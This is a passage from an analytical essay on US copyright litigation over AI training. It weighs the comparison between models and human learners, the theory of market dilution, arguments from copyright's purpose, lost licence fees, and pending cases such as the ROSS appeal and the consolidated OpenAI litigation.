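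By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* book but only about 0.13 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Models probably memorise more of popular books because people quote them all over the internet, so the same sentences appear many times in the training data.

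The study therefore refutes both the claim that models keep only general patterns and the claim that a model is a compressed library of everything in its training set. It tested a limited selection of books, so it doesn't show what share of all books models memorise. But it suggests that writers of less famous books will often struggle to show that a model retains their text. Consistent with this, Chhabria found that Llama could not generate enough text from the books of the plaintiffs in his case "to matter".

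People also memorise long texts. Actors learn long parts, and some Muslims know the entire Quran by heart. An actor doesn't need a licence to memorise a play, but if the play is under copyright, the theatre needs one to perform it in public. If a judge treated a model in the same way, the developer would be free to let it memorise books but would be liable when it reproduced them for users. That is close to Alsup's position. He emphasised that Anthropic had placed filters between its models and the public, and that the authors didn't allege any infringing text had reached a user. If any had, he wrote, the authors "would have a different case".

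Charlesworth argues that models do tend to produce infringing copies. She also describes retrieval-augmented generation, which involves a kind of copying that the comparison with learning doesn't cover. The system searches for material online and copies it while answering a user's question, for instance about an event that happened after training ended. This is more like a student taking a book into an exam than remembering what it said, so these copies would need a separate justification even if the defence of training as learning succeeded completely.

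The music publishers' suit against Anthropic, *Concord v. Anthropic*, concerns both training and output. In 2024, Newhoff grouped it with the *Times* case as one where copying was easier to demonstrate. In their *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in March, the publishers asked the court to rule that Anthropic had copied 499 of their works both in training Claude and in its output, and that neither was fair use. The court could agree with Alsup that the training was lawful and still rule for the publishers on the output.

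## Whether AI output competes with authors and serves copyright's purpose

Judge Alsup again used the comparison with human learning in *Bartz* when discussing the fourth fair use factor, harm to the market for a work. The authors feared that Claude would generate many books that would compete with theirs. Alsup wrote that this was no different from complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". He said the Copyright Act is not concerned with that kind of displacement.

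The example appeals to a sound intuition. If a school teaches ten thousand pupils to write well, a few may become thriller writers and take readers from established ones. The established writers have no claim against the school, even if its teachers assigned their novels in class.

### Two replies to the schoolchildren

Newhoff replied in *AI Works Do Not “Compete” with Works of Authorship*, on The Illusion of More. He dislikes comparing machines with pupils, but his main objection concerns what each produces. A pupil who writes a story becomes an author, and copyright exists to encourage authors. Purely machine-made output has no author, so copyright doesn't protect it, and Newhoff says nobody should call it a "work" that the law was meant to bring about. He would have judges call it "material", or "slop" if they prefer. He calls the belief that copyright law treats such output as welcome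 competition the "competition fallacy".

Judge Chhabria criticized Alsup on different grounds in *Kadrey*. Teaching children to write, he said, "is not remotely like" making a product with which one person could generate "countless competing works" in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He was concerned about market dilution, which is harm to authors from a flood of machine-made works of the same kind, even if none copies a particular work. He expected this argument to win many cases for authors, though the plaintiffs before him had barely made it. Newhoff agrees with this criticism of Alsup but wishes Chhabria had used a word other than "competing", because competition is "generally creative" and dilution "generally destructive".

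The two replies lead to different results when a person helps write the books. Suppose a romance novelist plans a series, has a model draft it, rewrites the drafts enough to count as their author, and publishes forty books a year. Newhoff's objection is much weaker here because these are works of authorship, but Chhabria's still applies because other romance novelists must compete with those forty books. Chhabria's reply also fits the fourth factor better, because that factor concerns the effect on the market regardless of who wrote the competing books.

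However, the complaint can't rest on cheap production alone. Photography put many painters of portrait miniatures out of work in the nineteenth century, and copyright gave them no remedy because camera makers hadn't copied the miniatures. AI developers did copy the books, and dilution matters in law only because they need a defence for that copying.

### Whether AI output is competition

Newhoff objected to talk of competition before either ruling. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US law against unfair competition, suggested that training on creators' work without consent might be an unfair practice. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Matthew Sag and Christopher Sprigman replied that competition always lowers producers' returns, for novels as much as for groceries. They said a model's output is "lawful competition" if it isn't substantially similar to anything the model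 was trained on.

Newhoff answered that December in *Things We Don't Need: Generative AI*, on The Illusion of More. He accused the professors of treating art like any other product. He wrote that publishers compete to some extent, but authors don't compete in the usual sense, because no novelist wants every reader's undivided attention and artists need one another. He also took the professors to mean that it doesn't matter if AI displaces human authors. But in the passage he quotes, they say only that copyright law permits the competition, and someone can believe that and still regret the displacement.

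Newhoff is partly right that authors don't compete with each other. Someone who loves a detective novel often looks for another, so one writer's success can help the rest. But a reader who finishes one book a month has to choose between authors. Newhoff later describes authors as in "'perfect competition' or non-competition", which doesn't support his point, since economists use "perfect competition" for markets in which many sellers offer interchangeable goods.

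His denial that AI output competes is also hard to reconcile with his support for the market dilution argument. A flood of machine-made books can hurt authors if readers buy those books instead of the authors' own, or if readers can't find the authors' books among them. Either way, the machine-made books compete with the authors' books for money or attention. Newhoff has to accept that AI output competes in this ordinary sense or drop the claim that dilution harms authors.

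Newhoff can still say that the competition between AI output and authors is not the kind copyright is meant to encourage, and this seems to be what he means. When another group of law professors wrote that copyright is supposed to promote similar but non-infringing works, he called the statement "legally correct but factually misleading" because, in his view, they wrongly assumed that AI output consists of works.

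The runner broke a rule against taking drugs, but the human authorship requirement doesn't forbid anyone to sell machine output. It only denies that output protection. Jane Austen's novels are also unprotected, so any publisher may reprint them. They surely take some readers from living novelists, yet nobody counts this as a harm that copyright should prevent. So the lack of protection can't by itself make AI output the wrong kind of competition. Newhoff needs a further argument, which he finds in the purpose of copyright.

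### The argument from copyright's purpose

Newhoff argued in February 2023, and again in his Illusion of More post on music generators, that a developer can't claim fair use for a use that replaces human authors. Copyright's purpose is to promote authorship, he reasons, and in law authors are human. Fair use exists to further that purpose, and replacing human authors works against it. He adds that it would be "preposterous" for a judge to apply a defence within copyright law in a way that made copyright law collapse.

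He made a shorter version of the argument to the Copyright Office, which quoted it in its 2025 report on AI training. He wrote that a potential threat to authorship "cannot, by definition, 'promote the progress' of 'authorship.'"

Newhoff gives his fullest account in *The Courts Should Embrace the Novelty of Generative AI in Copyright Law*, published on Illusion of More in July 2025. He concedes that the AI industry's objection to market dilution "has some merit under traditional fair use analysis". Judges applying the fourth factor have usually looked at harm to the particular works in the lawsuit. They don't ordinarily consider whether copying all sound recordings to build a machine that makes different ones harms sound recordings as a whole. Newhoff wants them to start doing so because he thinks no earlier technology threatened authorship itself.

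Newhoff is openly asking judges to extend the law. This is surprisingly bold, given that he didn't want Congress to rule out fair use for training. If a use that threatens authorship could never be fair use, courts would decide many cases before looking at their facts.

Newhoff again makes an exception for creators' tools, such as a model that helps a novelist find a new idea. But he says other people can use the same model to fill Amazon and Spotify with slop, and judges probably can't get enough facts to tell whether it does more good than harm. Since the defendant normally has to prove fair use, that uncertainty ought to count against the developer. In *Kadrey*, though, the authors lost for lack of evidence, and Newhoff offers no figures on how much slop there is or how much harm it does.

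Newhoff also assumes that most AI output will remain unprotected. In The Illusion of More's *DC Circuit Affirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright*, he welcomed an appeals court's ruling that Stephen Thaler could not copyright a picture his program had made autonomously. But he thought the artist Jason Allen's case was harder. Allen argues that he used the image generator Midjourney as a tool to realise a picture he had already conceived, and Newhoff found this plausible. Edward Lee goes much further in *Prompting Progress*. He argues that the Copyright Office is wrong to exclude AI-generated works, and that neither the statute nor the Constitution requires an author to predict the final result. If judges came to agree with Lee, much of what Newhoff calls "material" would become works of authorship, and his argument would cover far less.

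### Useful machines that create no protected works

Newhoff would deny fair use to a product whose purpose is "either destructive or irrelevant to the purpose of copyright law". Excluding products that are merely "irrelevant" is too strict. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that people could lawfully record television programmes at home to watch later, so Sony could go on selling video recorders. The recordings added no new creative works. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), an essay by a think tank that opposes the dilution theory, credits the decision with benefiting both viewers and creators.

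In an earlier post, Newhoff distinguished the video recorder from generative AI on the grounds that nobody built the recorder by feeding millions of films into a computer, and it didn't make new films. These differences are real, but they suggest that generative AI is a problem because it may harm authors. They don't show that a technology must produce protected works to qualify for fair use. Newhoff's argument would be stronger if he kept the word "destructive" and dropped "irrelevant".

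He also applies the test to popular online videos that combine human scripts with AI-generated pictures. He says their makers want a share of advertising revenue, so copyright didn't motivate them and their videos can't further its purpose. The same reasoning would exclude a comedian who films herself in her kitchen for advertising money, but copyright protects her video.

Lee defends AI developers using a broader idea of progress. The Constitution empowers Congress to "promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts", and Lee counts technological progress as well as creative progress. In *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, he describes AI as a profoundly significant innovation for the country and its economy. He thinks training becomes more transformative when it lets people generate new works that don't infringe. He would judge outputs separately, use by use, so a near-copy could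 still infringe. The United States (2026) also supports the developers, citing achievements such as an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

In his post on music generators, Newhoff answers that a transformative use needs a different purpose from the original's, and that technological novelty is irrelevant. A novelist could add that the geometry result doesn't show that the company needed her book, or that it couldn't have paid for it. Still, the result weakens the claim that generative AI merely replaces authors. Newhoff was discussing Udio, which makes songs for people to listen to, and the claim fits Udio much better than it fits a model that also does mathematics.

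His argument also depends on copyright being a real incentive. In The Illusion of More's *A Response to Post Humanist Copyright Paper by Matt Blaszczyk*, he defends that view against scholars who say copyright does little to motivate individual artists. He grants that many artists create because "they can't not create", but says most also want to earn a living from it. People who can't help writing would presumably keep writing in a market flooded with AI output, though with less time for it if they needed other jobs.

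The loss would be greater for books that cost a lot to research. Newhoff gives a good example from Basbanes and Gage's lawsuit. Basbanes spent forty years gathering research materials at his own expense, and they filled 365 packing boxes when Texas A&M University acquired them in 2015. A model can summarise what he found, but only after someone has done the research. If such books stopped paying for themselves, readers would lose knowledge as well as prose, which would be a loss of progress by Lee's own broad standard.

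### The case against market dilution

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks treating market dilution as a copyright harm would do more damage than the dilution itself. In *Don't Rewrite Copyright Over AI Hype* (August 2026), EFF argues that the theory would give publishers "unchecked veto power" over anything that might compete with a work they own. They could in effect claim whole genres and styles, which copyright has always left free.

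That overstates the danger. Fair use comes up only when somebody has copied protected expression. A novelist who writes a vampire romance without copying anyone's text needs no fair use defence, however many readers she wins from other vampire romances. But dilution would give authors some indirect control over books that infringe nothing, because it would let them stop or charge for the copying that made those books possible. EFF and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, put the objection more carefully in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), filed in another California case, *In re Mosaic*. They argue that copyright is meant to inhibit infringement rather than creative competition, and that speculative harms shouldn't block useful general-purpose tools.

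Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad fair use, worries that the theory would spread beyond AI. "A legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it", it told the judge in the OpenAI cases (quoted in Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). A writing school that photocopied short stories for its classes might one day have its graduates' sales counted against it. Chhabria's emphasis on scale offers some protection, since twenty graduates a year can't flood a market, but judges would have to decide how many books it takes to do so.

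Newhoff takes Chhabria's remarks as a signal that dilution has a legal foundation. Sag points out that they are dicta, meaning comments that didn't determine the outcome, and that Chhabria made them without full argument from the parties. The Copyright Office has endorsed the theory. Justice Department lawyers, however, call it "deeply flawed", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026). They argue that a book that merely shares a genre with the works used in training does no harm that counts under the fourth factor.

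### Lost licence fees

Authors also argue, under the fourth factor, that a developer who could have bought a licence and didn't has deprived the owner of a fee. This argument doesn't depend on any theory about competition or copyright's purpose. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected it as circular. The developer owes a fee only if training isn't fair use, so the missing fee can't help to prove that it isn't.

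In his July 2025 post, Newhoff quotes Keith Kupferschmid, who runs the Copyright Alliance. Kupferschmid replies that the circularity arises only when the licensing market is hypothetical, but developers already pay for training material. The Copyright Alliance made the same argument in its October brief against OpenAI. This argument has some support in *Texaco*, where the appeals court counted lost licensing revenue against Texaco because publishers already had a workable way to license photocopying.

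Newhoff notices that this argument is limited by one of the rulings Chhabria cited, in which the court held that owners can't block a transformative use merely by offering to license it. Authors could then rely on lost fees mainly where they had already shown that the training wasn't transformative. The Justice Department also objects that perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford the fees. The Copyright Office had been more hopeful about licensing and suggested collective schemes to fill any gaps, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*.

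### Where the cases stand

Because *Bartz* settled, no appeals court will review what Alsup said about schoolchildren. The first federal appeals ruling on AI training, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, came on 29 September 2026 and went against the developer, ROSS. Its contractors had turned thousands of headnotes, the short legal summaries in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service, into questions for training ROSS's search tool. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

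ROSS argued that its customers never saw the headnotes. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court answered that the use was "minimally transformative, at best", because Westlaw and ROSS both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. ROSS could have written its questions from millions of free court opinions, and the court held that ease, unlike necessity, doesn't justify copying. The fourth factor favoured Thomson Reuters because ROSS meant to replace Westlaw, and some law firms did switch. The court didn't need to consider market dilution, since this was traditional market harm.

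The opinion says that such software is "effectively learning to recognize patterns", but ROSS still lost. So a developer can't win just by showing that its software learned something from the copies. But the court based its ruling on what ROSS's product was for and didn't decide whether machines learn as people do. ROSS's tool also wasn't generative, as Alsup had noted. Lawyers expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in the generative AI cases almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

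The largest of those cases is the consolidated litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. The plaintiffs include the *New York Times*, the publisher Ziff Davis and a proposed class of authors, among them George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, which would settle fair use without a trial. Their last briefs were due on 6 November, and as of September he had not set a hearing date, according to REVERA's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case*.

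According to a count Kang cites, outside groups have filed 56 briefs, 29 for the plaintiffs and 19 for the defendants, and at least 44 of the 56 discuss market dilution. The Association of American Publishers warned that publishers could lose revenue and visibility to AI-generated books. Unions in the creative industries quoted an early OpenAI employee, who predicted that better models would make genre novelists more worried about "us substituting for them on Amazon". The quotation is evidence that somebody at the company foresaw the harm, but it doesn't show how many sales novelists have lost.

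Stein must follow *Texaco* and the Google Books ruling, which come from the appeals court above him, but not *Bartz*, *Kadrey* or the ROSS decision. OpenAI and Microsoft rely on the comparison with human learning, so he may be the next judge to say whether it matters.
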